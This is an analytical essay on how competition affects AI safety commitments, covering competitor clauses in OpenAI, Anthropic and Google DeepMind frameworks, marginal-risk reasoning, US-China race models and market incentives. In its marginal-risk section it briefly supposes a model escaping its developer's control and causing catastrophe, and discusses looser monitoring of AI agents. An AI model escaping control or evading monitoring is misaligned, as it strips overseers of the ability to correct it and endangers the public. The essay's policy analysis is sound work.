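The exception may end soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model was close to the "Critical" level of hacking ability. But OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. Constantin also put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which a less careful rival could avoid.

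### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a stricter promise. The company would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk below an acceptable level, and it would have to pause if those precautions weren't ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

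Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. The version in force in early December, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened yet. It changed the promise because it expected competitors to make it too damaging to keep, though no particular release had done so.

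The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use it, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. These precautions are useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

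Three further commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay.

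These commitments leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments don't cover. The second commitment also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of proving its safety, the chance that all four would do so would be about 41 percent.

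The gap could soon matter. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One version of that threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told American regulators on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

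### Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's promise to step aside

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework. It argued that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them, and warned that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This resembles the coordination game described earlier, because two companies with such a policy could both be careful or both be careless without violating it.

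Google DeepMind has since revised the framework twice. The April 2026 version adds "tracked capability levels" in some risk areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders. A condition about rivals is hard to enforce under such a system because the company that wants to relax a rule also judges whether the evidence justifies doing so.

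OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in its 2018 Charter, committing to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2013 race model's terms, such a promise lowers enmity, because a company that intends to help the winner loses less by coming second.

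But to keep the promise, OpenAI would have to declare a competitor safer and nearer to success than itself, and persuade its investors to accept that. The Charter also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any influence. Euronews (2026) found that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise. The Charter was still on the company's website in August, so OpenAI had not openly withdrawn the promise.

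### When another dangerous model adds little risk

OpenAI's exception rests on the idea of marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds when other models already exist. If criminals can already download a model that helps them break into computers, blocking the same help in a second model may protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses the same idea to decide what safety frameworks should cover, based on whether a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research centre GovAI, points out that catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute probabilities, but two models can be compared without them.

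The argument holds when the two models are true substitutes. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. If the same attackers could cause the same harm with either model, a second unprotected model leaves the chance at 10 percent. Substitution is most plausible when the first model has open weights, because nobody can recall it.

The argument fails when each model is a separate source of danger. If the 10 percent is instead the chance that a model escapes its developer's control and causes the catastrophe, a second such model with an independent risk raises the total to 19 percent, so the second company adds almost as much risk as the first. The argument therefore applies much better to misuse than to loss of control, and a company shouldn't use a rival's weak protection against criminals to justify looser monitoring of its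 own AI agents.

Even for misuse, the argument holds only if the models are about equally capable and equally easy to get. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, so the argument has some force for a model at that level, but little for a closed model several months ahead of anything criminals can download. A rival's closed model is also a weak excuse, because the rival might soon fix its safeguards.

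Acting on the argument can also leave every company in a bad position, even if the argument is true for each one. If five companies sell equally dangerous models without safeguards, each can correctly say that restoring its own would achieve nothing, even though the 10 percent risk would disappear if all five did so.

Risk can also build up gradually when the point of comparison moves. The GovAI brief notes that a company can compare its new model with a competitor's, with its own previous one, or with the state of the world at an earlier date. If every model is 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, though each comparison with the previous model shows only a small increase. Comparing against a fixed date avoids this. In its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models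 of 2023.

Anthropic's policy also makes it harder to use the marginal-risk argument without scrutiny. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must approve the risk report. When Anthropic relies on the argument because the danger from the whole industry is high, it must also explain how its models and precautions compare with those of its competitors. OpenAI's exception does not require approval from outside management, but it sets a limit relative to the rival, which Anthropic's policy does not.

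### Twelve weeks, eight weeks and four

Provisions of this kind can interact. Suppose companies A, B and C finish training equally dangerous models on the same day and plan to test them for 12, 8 and 4 weeks. Real frameworks set standards for safeguards rather than testing times, but weeks make the example easier to follow. C has no rule about competitors. A and B may each shorten their testing to match a rival that releases first.

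C releases after four weeks. A and B have also tested for four weeks by then, so both release immediately, and total testing falls from 24 weeks to 12. The provision alone can't push anyone below four weeks, because A and B only copy C. In the next round, C might cut its tests to two weeks to regain its lead, and the others could then cut theirs to match. The table shows the weeks of testing under different rules, listed in the order A, B, C.

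| Rule for A and B | C tests for 4 weeks | C cuts to 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Never adjust | 12, 8, 4 | 12, 8, 2 |
| Match immediately | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Give two weeks' public notice each time | 6, 6, 4 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Stay one week above C | 5, 5, 4 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Never go below six weeks | 6, 6, 4 | 6, 6, 2 |

If C keeps cutting, only a fixed minimum stops the decline. Public notice slows it and gives customers, staff and regulators time to object, but A and B still end up two weeks above C's level. If they treated the first notice as permanent, they could start the next round at four weeks with no delay. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer works like the one-week margin, which also moves down with C.

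Requiring proof that C's model is dangerous prevents A and B from using just any short test by C as an excuse. If C tests briefly because its model is weak or its automated tests are good, A and B stay at 12 and 8 weeks. If C's model is dangerous and badly protected, the requirement only delays the fall in testing time until the proof is gathered. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk could prevent the fall completely, if someone other than OpenAI's leadership checked that the condition was met.

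Slowing the fall in testing time also rewards C for cutting its tests. If A and B always matched C immediately, C would gain no lead and would have less reason to cut. With notice, C gains a two-week lead. With a six-week minimum that binds only A and B, C's lead is two weeks at first and four after the second cut. A minimum that binds all three would remove this reward, because C would also have to test for six weeks, but no company can impose that on its rivals through its own framework.

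A can also protect its standard with a head start. If it finished training at least eight weeks before C, it could complete all 12 weeks of tests by the time C released its model. Conditional provisions are therefore most dangerous when no company has much of a lead, as is now the case among the leading ones.

### Whether an honest condition is better

Defenders of the revised policies argue that an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one that competition would force any company to break. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred a flexible policy to one that bound the company in advance. An unconditional promise may lead governments to put off regulation because they believe the company will stop by itself, and it may tempt the company to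 decide that its model hasn't crossed the threshold for stopping. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

Critics reply that a promise is useful mainly because it still applies when it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see all such promises as worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. In an earlier critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he wrote that "Reality does not grade on a curve" while acknowledging that other developers shared some of OpenAI's faults.

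The critics are right that adding conditions does not make a promise reliable. Anthropic's board can change the new policy after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the change by the day it takes effect. A rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely much on a commitment that might disappear that quickly. A conditional promise would be more credible if the company had to wait, say, six months before weakening it.

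The defence also depends on the claim that a company cannot realistically hold back alone, which events in late 2026 make less certain. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, although its policy no longer contained the old commitment to pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it described the decision as damaging to its competitive position. Both companies were evidently able to accept some delay. But each chose when to pause, and Anthropic's pause covers general release, so it can keep improving its models privately. The old promise would have required it to stop training too, for as long as its precautions were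 inadequate.

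## Whether the United States and China must follow each other

The claim that competitors must match each other looks stronger for the United States and China than for their companies. A government can overrule a company that weakens its safety rules in response to a rival, but nobody can reliably overrule either country.

### The case for keeping up

A country with far better AI than its rival might be able to find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry the rival's nuclear missiles, or run a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but a government can't be sure of that in advance.

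Waiting looks even more dangerous if AI can speed up AI research. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another when its AI starts making its research five times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader will have done work that would have taken 15 months at the old pace. A three-month lead that would otherwise hardly matter might therefore decide a war.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in June 2024. He argued that a healthy American lead would also help safety, because the United States could give up part of it to spend longer on alignment. But a government that believes every month counts may be unwilling to do that. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an American monopoly could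 empower a dictator at home.

The Trump administration has made winning the AI race its policy. Its AI Action Plan says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, shares this fear and has said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

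### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that competition in military AI isn't a race because it has no end. The United States could win the race to the Moon by landing there, but AI weapons will keep improving and rivals will keep copying them. Arbel and Tokson think a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They say American policymakers should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

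Racing ahead may also help the rival. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but its release showed other developers that long reasoning was worth pursuing. Arbel and Tokson add that the American lead had rested largely on chips and money, and that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete more easily. They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and practical skills that rivals cannot download.

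If this is right, slowing the leader would also slow the follower, at least where the follower learns from the leader. That is a good answer to the fear that American restraint would hand the lead to China. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the two countries must match each other's capabilities. That claim doesn't depend on the race having an end, because a country that is three years from catching up could lose a war in the meantime.

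Arbel and Tokson expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so they conclude that a lagging country would soon catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. But reaching that stage wouldn't be enough to close the gap. In the earlier example, the follower would stop losing ground when its research also became five times as fast, but it would stay 15 months' work behind until something slowed the leader, perhaps a shortage of electricity. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of the American total, though Arbel and Tokson wrongly say it exceeded the capacity of the whole US grid.

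### Different routes

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the two countries are taking different routes. Chinese policy partly supports this. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. The plan aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with models some months behind the best.

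Alibaba also plans to spend much less than the largest American technology companies. It promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. This gap doesn't prove that Chinese companies lack ambition, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

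Some Chinese leaders do want AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to both developing AGI and its risks. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. But the United States has not always acted as if it were in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the US decision to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to keep every advantage would have been unlikely to make that decision.

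The two armed forces watch each other more closely. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Officials justified the plan by pointing to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The United States was therefore competing with China by using AI to counter its conventional strength, rather than by copying a Chinese capability.

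China's military has planned for "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated from purchasing records that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, an amount similar in scale to the Pentagon's. But CSET's Sam Bresnick reported in 2024 that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust.

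These experts' caution contrasts with an order by Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, to bring AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials rarely state the safety-erosion claim so openly as policy, although the quote doesn't show which precautions the military dropped. Competition hasn't ruled out every limit, since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

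Neither country has had to copy the other's whole AI strategy so far. The pressure to match the other is stronger for military uses such as finding targets or defending networks, where being a year late could matter in a war. It would grow much stronger if either government believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### When the country behind takes the risk

A country that falls behind may give up, wait or gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states that each want to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may advance a level after each period. A state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more capable version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster for both. At level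 3 the technology is completely safe and reliable, so a state that waits may reach that level without taking any risk.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, as in the 2013 race model, and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, leaving aside the small chance that either learns more between attempts. Each time the leader uses its well-understood version, it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each time the laggard uses its less mature version, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise, the attempt fails harmlessly and the state can try again.

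If the laggard drops out, the leader eventually wins with a probability of 13/14, or 93 percent, and otherwise causes a disaster. The laggard's expected payoff is then −0.93e − 0.07, where e is its enmity. If the laggard competes and its own attempt settles the contest, the probability of disaster is 11/14, and its expected payoff is −0.79. The laggard therefore prefers to compete when e is above about 0.77, which raises the chance of disaster from 7 percent to 43 percent.

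The laggard becomes more cautious if it catches up, because it can use the same safer version as the leader. In this example, the chance of disaster falls back to 7 percent. The laggard also holds back if its technology is too poor. If the chance of winning fell by two percentage points for both states, leaving the laggard with 1 percent, it would gamble only at an enmity above 0.91. At moderate enmity, catching up instead raises the danger, because the laggard stays out while it is behind and joins in once it is capable enough.

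In the 2013 model, the danger is greatest when rivals are close. Stafford and colleagues instead warn about a hostile country that is behind but still has a chance of winning. China could be such a country if its companies trail by only a few months. American limits on chip exports would discourage such a country from racing only if they left it too far behind to try. Until then, the limits might make an early gamble more attractive. Stafford and colleagues advise against trying to fine-tune the gap. They would rather reduce enmity, and doing so never increases the risk in their model.

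They also find that making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back if each use of its best version has a 17 to 20 percent chance of disaster. Below 17 percent, both states always use their best versions. Cutting the chance from 18 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk, because the laggard would no longer hold back. A much larger cut would lower the overall risk even with both states using their best versions.

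The model assumes that one state can win permanently, which Arbel and Tokson deny. If a lead is only temporary, losing the race does less harm and e should be lower. But the state that is behind acts on how much harm it expects from losing, and it may be wrong.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies made an error of this kind in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, they estimated, with very little direct evidence, how many such missiles it could deploy.

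| Date | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| Estimate of August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The 1958 figures were estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians treated them as a forecast. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The estimate then fell within a few months because of new satellite photographs, and the United States turned out to have more missiles than the Soviet Union.

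The American build-up continued after the correction, and the United States had more than 1,000 missiles in 1965. The US Air Force wanted even more, and manufacturers and voters had come to expect the programme. Americans' mistaken belief that they were behind had helped to put the Soviet Union well behind them. That disadvantage was probably one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for taking the huge risk of sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

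AI is different because anyone can test China's public models and see that they trail the best American ones. Americans are more likely to misjudge China's intentions, or what its companies and armed forces keep private. Many American officials believe that China is racing towards superintelligence and will not stop. If they are wrong, an American rush to build it first could persuade China to start racing.

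In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it encourages haste and makes scientists less willing to work with supposed enemies. They added that such talk can set off the race it describes. Arbel and Tokson point to the same loop, in which each country invests because it fears the other, then takes the other's investment as proof that its fear was justified.

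Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2026, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Many of its promoters work in the technology industry, which benefits when fear of China leads to subsidies or lighter regulation. This interest is a reason to check their claims, but the claims could still be true, as Wu's statement about superintelligence suggests.

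It is hard to show that American rhetoric alone has changed Chinese policy. In May 2024 China set up a 344-billion-yuan fund (about $47 billion) for its chip industry, but two rounds of American export controls had already given it a practical reason to make its own chips, whatever American politicians were saying. The evidence that American actions have sped China up is therefore stronger than the evidence that American rhetoric has.

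### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage or attack could deter a country from building AI that would let it dominate the others. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country seemed close to building such AI, its rivals could secretly spoil the training of its models. If that failed, they could attack its data centres, first by hacking and finally with bombs.

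The main objection is that rivals would have to act before the advantage appeared, and without a clear signal. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a data centre training a decisive AI system may look much like one training an ordinary chatbot. Suppose a rival had a 70 percent chance of noticing an attempt in time, a 60 percent chance of acting if it noticed, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it acted. It would stop only 21 percent of attempts. A government considering an attempt could still hold back for fear of war, but it could also decide that the odds were good.

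*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless research. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI project were visibly pulling far ahead. The threat to bomb a project would then be most believable when carrying it out was most dangerous. The threat would also give both countries a reason to hide their projects, which would make them harder to inspect under any later agreement.

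### The autumn of 2026

Chinese officials and commentators reacted with suspicion when the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, presented the calls as an attempt to preserve a commercial lead. The newspaper noted that Anthropic was still buying enormous amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares. It also objected that Dario Amodei's essay proposed similar limits on the pace of AI in China while supporting continued limits on chip exports to the country and stronger measures against distillation. When asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

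The newspaper has its own reasons to promote Chinese companies, but the objection is serious. A country that accepts equal limits on speed while it is behind may be agreeing to stay behind, especially if the leader also restricts its access to chips. China would need either some confidence that the limits would apply equally or a share of the benefits.

Xi was friendlier when he met Donald Trump in Washington on September 24, saying that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents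 would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The two governments even used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both: the White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement announced an "AI Dialogue".

On September 26, the day the summit's terms became public, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also said that America was leading by a lot. If that is true, the argument for racing is weaker, because a country far ahead can slow down without losing its lead and, by Dafoe's definition, is under little competitive pressure.

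Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more willing. On November 11 he said the United States wanted to discuss an incident channel and the exchange of methods for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Eight days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control.

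Xi's words committed China to little, since it hadn't offered to slow its own companies. But Trump's objection to opening up American AI doesn't apply well to the kind of exchange Bessent described, because a shared test for dangerous behaviour needn't reveal how to build a better model. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, while both countries kept building warheads.

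## When competition rewards safety

Companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to be careful, which rival governments mostly lack. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argues, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that she compares publishing a model's weaknesses to a car company releasing its crash-test studies.

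Competition rewards safety when the harm falls on the buyer and the buyer can notice it. A bank will drop a model that invents account balances. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because its own staff will never ask for that. Buyers also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

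Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to strangers as well as customers, but the victims have to show who caused the harm. This is feasible when an AI agent deletes someone's files, but much harder when a model slightly worsens millions of people's decisions. Courts are also slow, while a company profits from an early launch immediately. Like the liability rule of Choi and colleagues, lawsuits work less well when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

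Insurers cover the harms a company might be sued for, up to the limit of the policy. They can inspect the company before anything goes wrong and charge it more if it is careless. But if the premium doesn't depend on care, insurance makes carelessness cheaper. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another, and their mutual insurer takes its ratings into account when it sets premiums. AI insurers have no comparable record of accidents. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies.

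Loss of reputation can punish a company for almost any harm, including harm to strangers, as long as the public hears about it and knows whom to blame. A good reputation can also attract customers. In early 2026, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, as Axios reported (relayed in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). But that dispute over military use of AI was very public, so it doesn't show that customers would reward an extra month of testing, which they can't see.

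### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hopes that rivals will also copy its precautions. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. The idea is that if a leading developer adopts a precaution and still sells good models, its rivals will find it harder to explain why they haven't done the same. Once enough of them have adopted it, governments can make it compulsory. Rivals could in principle copy precautions against any kind of harm, but they are more likely to copy the cheap ones. The plan also depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier, because few companies would feel pressure to imitate a developer without customers.

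Some safety practices have spread among AI companies. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks by March 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that some companies have built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. It also says that the frameworks informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

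Rivalry wasn't the only reason companies published safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework just before the deadline. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, notes that this was 17 months after Anthropic's. By comparison, OpenAI took two months to follow Anthropic with a command-line coding agent. The post accepts that customers can force developers to fix unreliable models quickly, but argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough.

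Companies can copy a weaker rule just as easily. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to lower their own commitments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies already consider rivals' models when they judge the risk of their own. This reasoning, which could justify lower safeguards, has spread along with the frameworks.

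Critics also object that by joining the frontier, Anthropic gave every other developer one more rival. In the 2013 race model, with maximum capability and enmity both at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. If the newcomer also persuaded all three teams to adopt precautions that don't slow them down, those precautions would have to add about 8 percentage points to everyone's safety to offset the risk added by its arrival.

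That target may be achievable, and if another company would have taken Anthropic's place anyway, Anthropic added no competitive pressure. But nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, and the company has an interest in believing that its presence helps. The frameworks are real evidence of good influence, but weaker evidence that this influence outweighs the extra competition, especially since several of the companies that copied them have since added exceptions.

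### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Most businesses pay a developer for access to a frontier model rather than train their own, and build their product on top. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one such provider and several competing firms, which could be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

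An agency's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of useful safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when N is 1, and β is how quickly training reduces that extra cost. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost.

Competing agencies buy more safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and so helps it take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The agency's incentive to invest is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is 2.33, and if β is 1, each agency ends up with about 53 percent more safety data than if they had decided jointly. This is the reverse of the claim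 that competition erodes safety.

Adding agencies can still make each one less safe, because they divide the market and each has fewer sales to protect. In the same example, going from two agencies to five cuts each one's safety data by about 17 percent, as long as the agencies do at least some of their own training.

The provider's training helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose its flat subscription captures half of the gain, and quadrupling its data only doubles the data's value to the agencies. The provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies make up the shortfall in training themselves, the finished chatbots are just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once.

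A legal minimum for the safety of the finished chatbots has no effect if the agencies already exceed it. A higher minimum makes the chatbots safer, though a very strict one could cut profits so far that agencies stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. A moderate minimum for the provider can raise the industry's profits, because the provider otherwise invests too little in safety. Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, since the provider passes the cost on.

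Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the firms in the main model ignore harm to outsiders unless it costs them money. The model also assumes that no one can gain by releasing first. Tsoy argues that competition between several providers would change their fees but not how much they invest in safety. That may be true for an established product, but it probably isn't for frontier developers, which also compete on speed.

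### Airlines after a crash

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only a weak effect afterwards. The response was small even though aviation should be a good case for market discipline, since crashes kill customers and everyone hears about them. Insurance covered most of the direct costs. Shareholders lost 0.94 percent on the day of a crash, according to the study as quoted in Havelaar's student thesis on airline shares.

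That loss is small compared with the harm. For an airline worth $5 billion, the loss would be $47 million. If the crash killed 150 people and we value each life at $10 million, a fairly common figure in American policy, the deaths alone would cost $1.5 billion, about 32 times as much.

Passengers forget quickly, too. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. *After the Crash*, a study of airlines' market shares, found that less than a year later passengers showed no detectable resistance to flying in DC-10s.

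A crash can also hurt airlines that had nothing to do with it. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found signs in share prices that passengers switch to direct competitors after a crash, but also that the crash damages other airlines. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' share prices also fall after large disasters. Each airline therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety, and little reason to advertise its own. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, writes that airlines in the 1930s avoided even showing mountains or night flights in advertisements, in case they made people think of crashes.

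This shared interest helped produce common rules. The industry pressed for the 1926 law that brought American aviation under federal safety regulation. Today anyone working in the system can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the combined reports for warning signs. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Gupta (2020), summarising a study of how aviation adopts AI, describes "a gentle race to the top" on safety. Because passengers punish crashes only weakly, the rules and shared reports have probably improved safety more than pressure from customers has.

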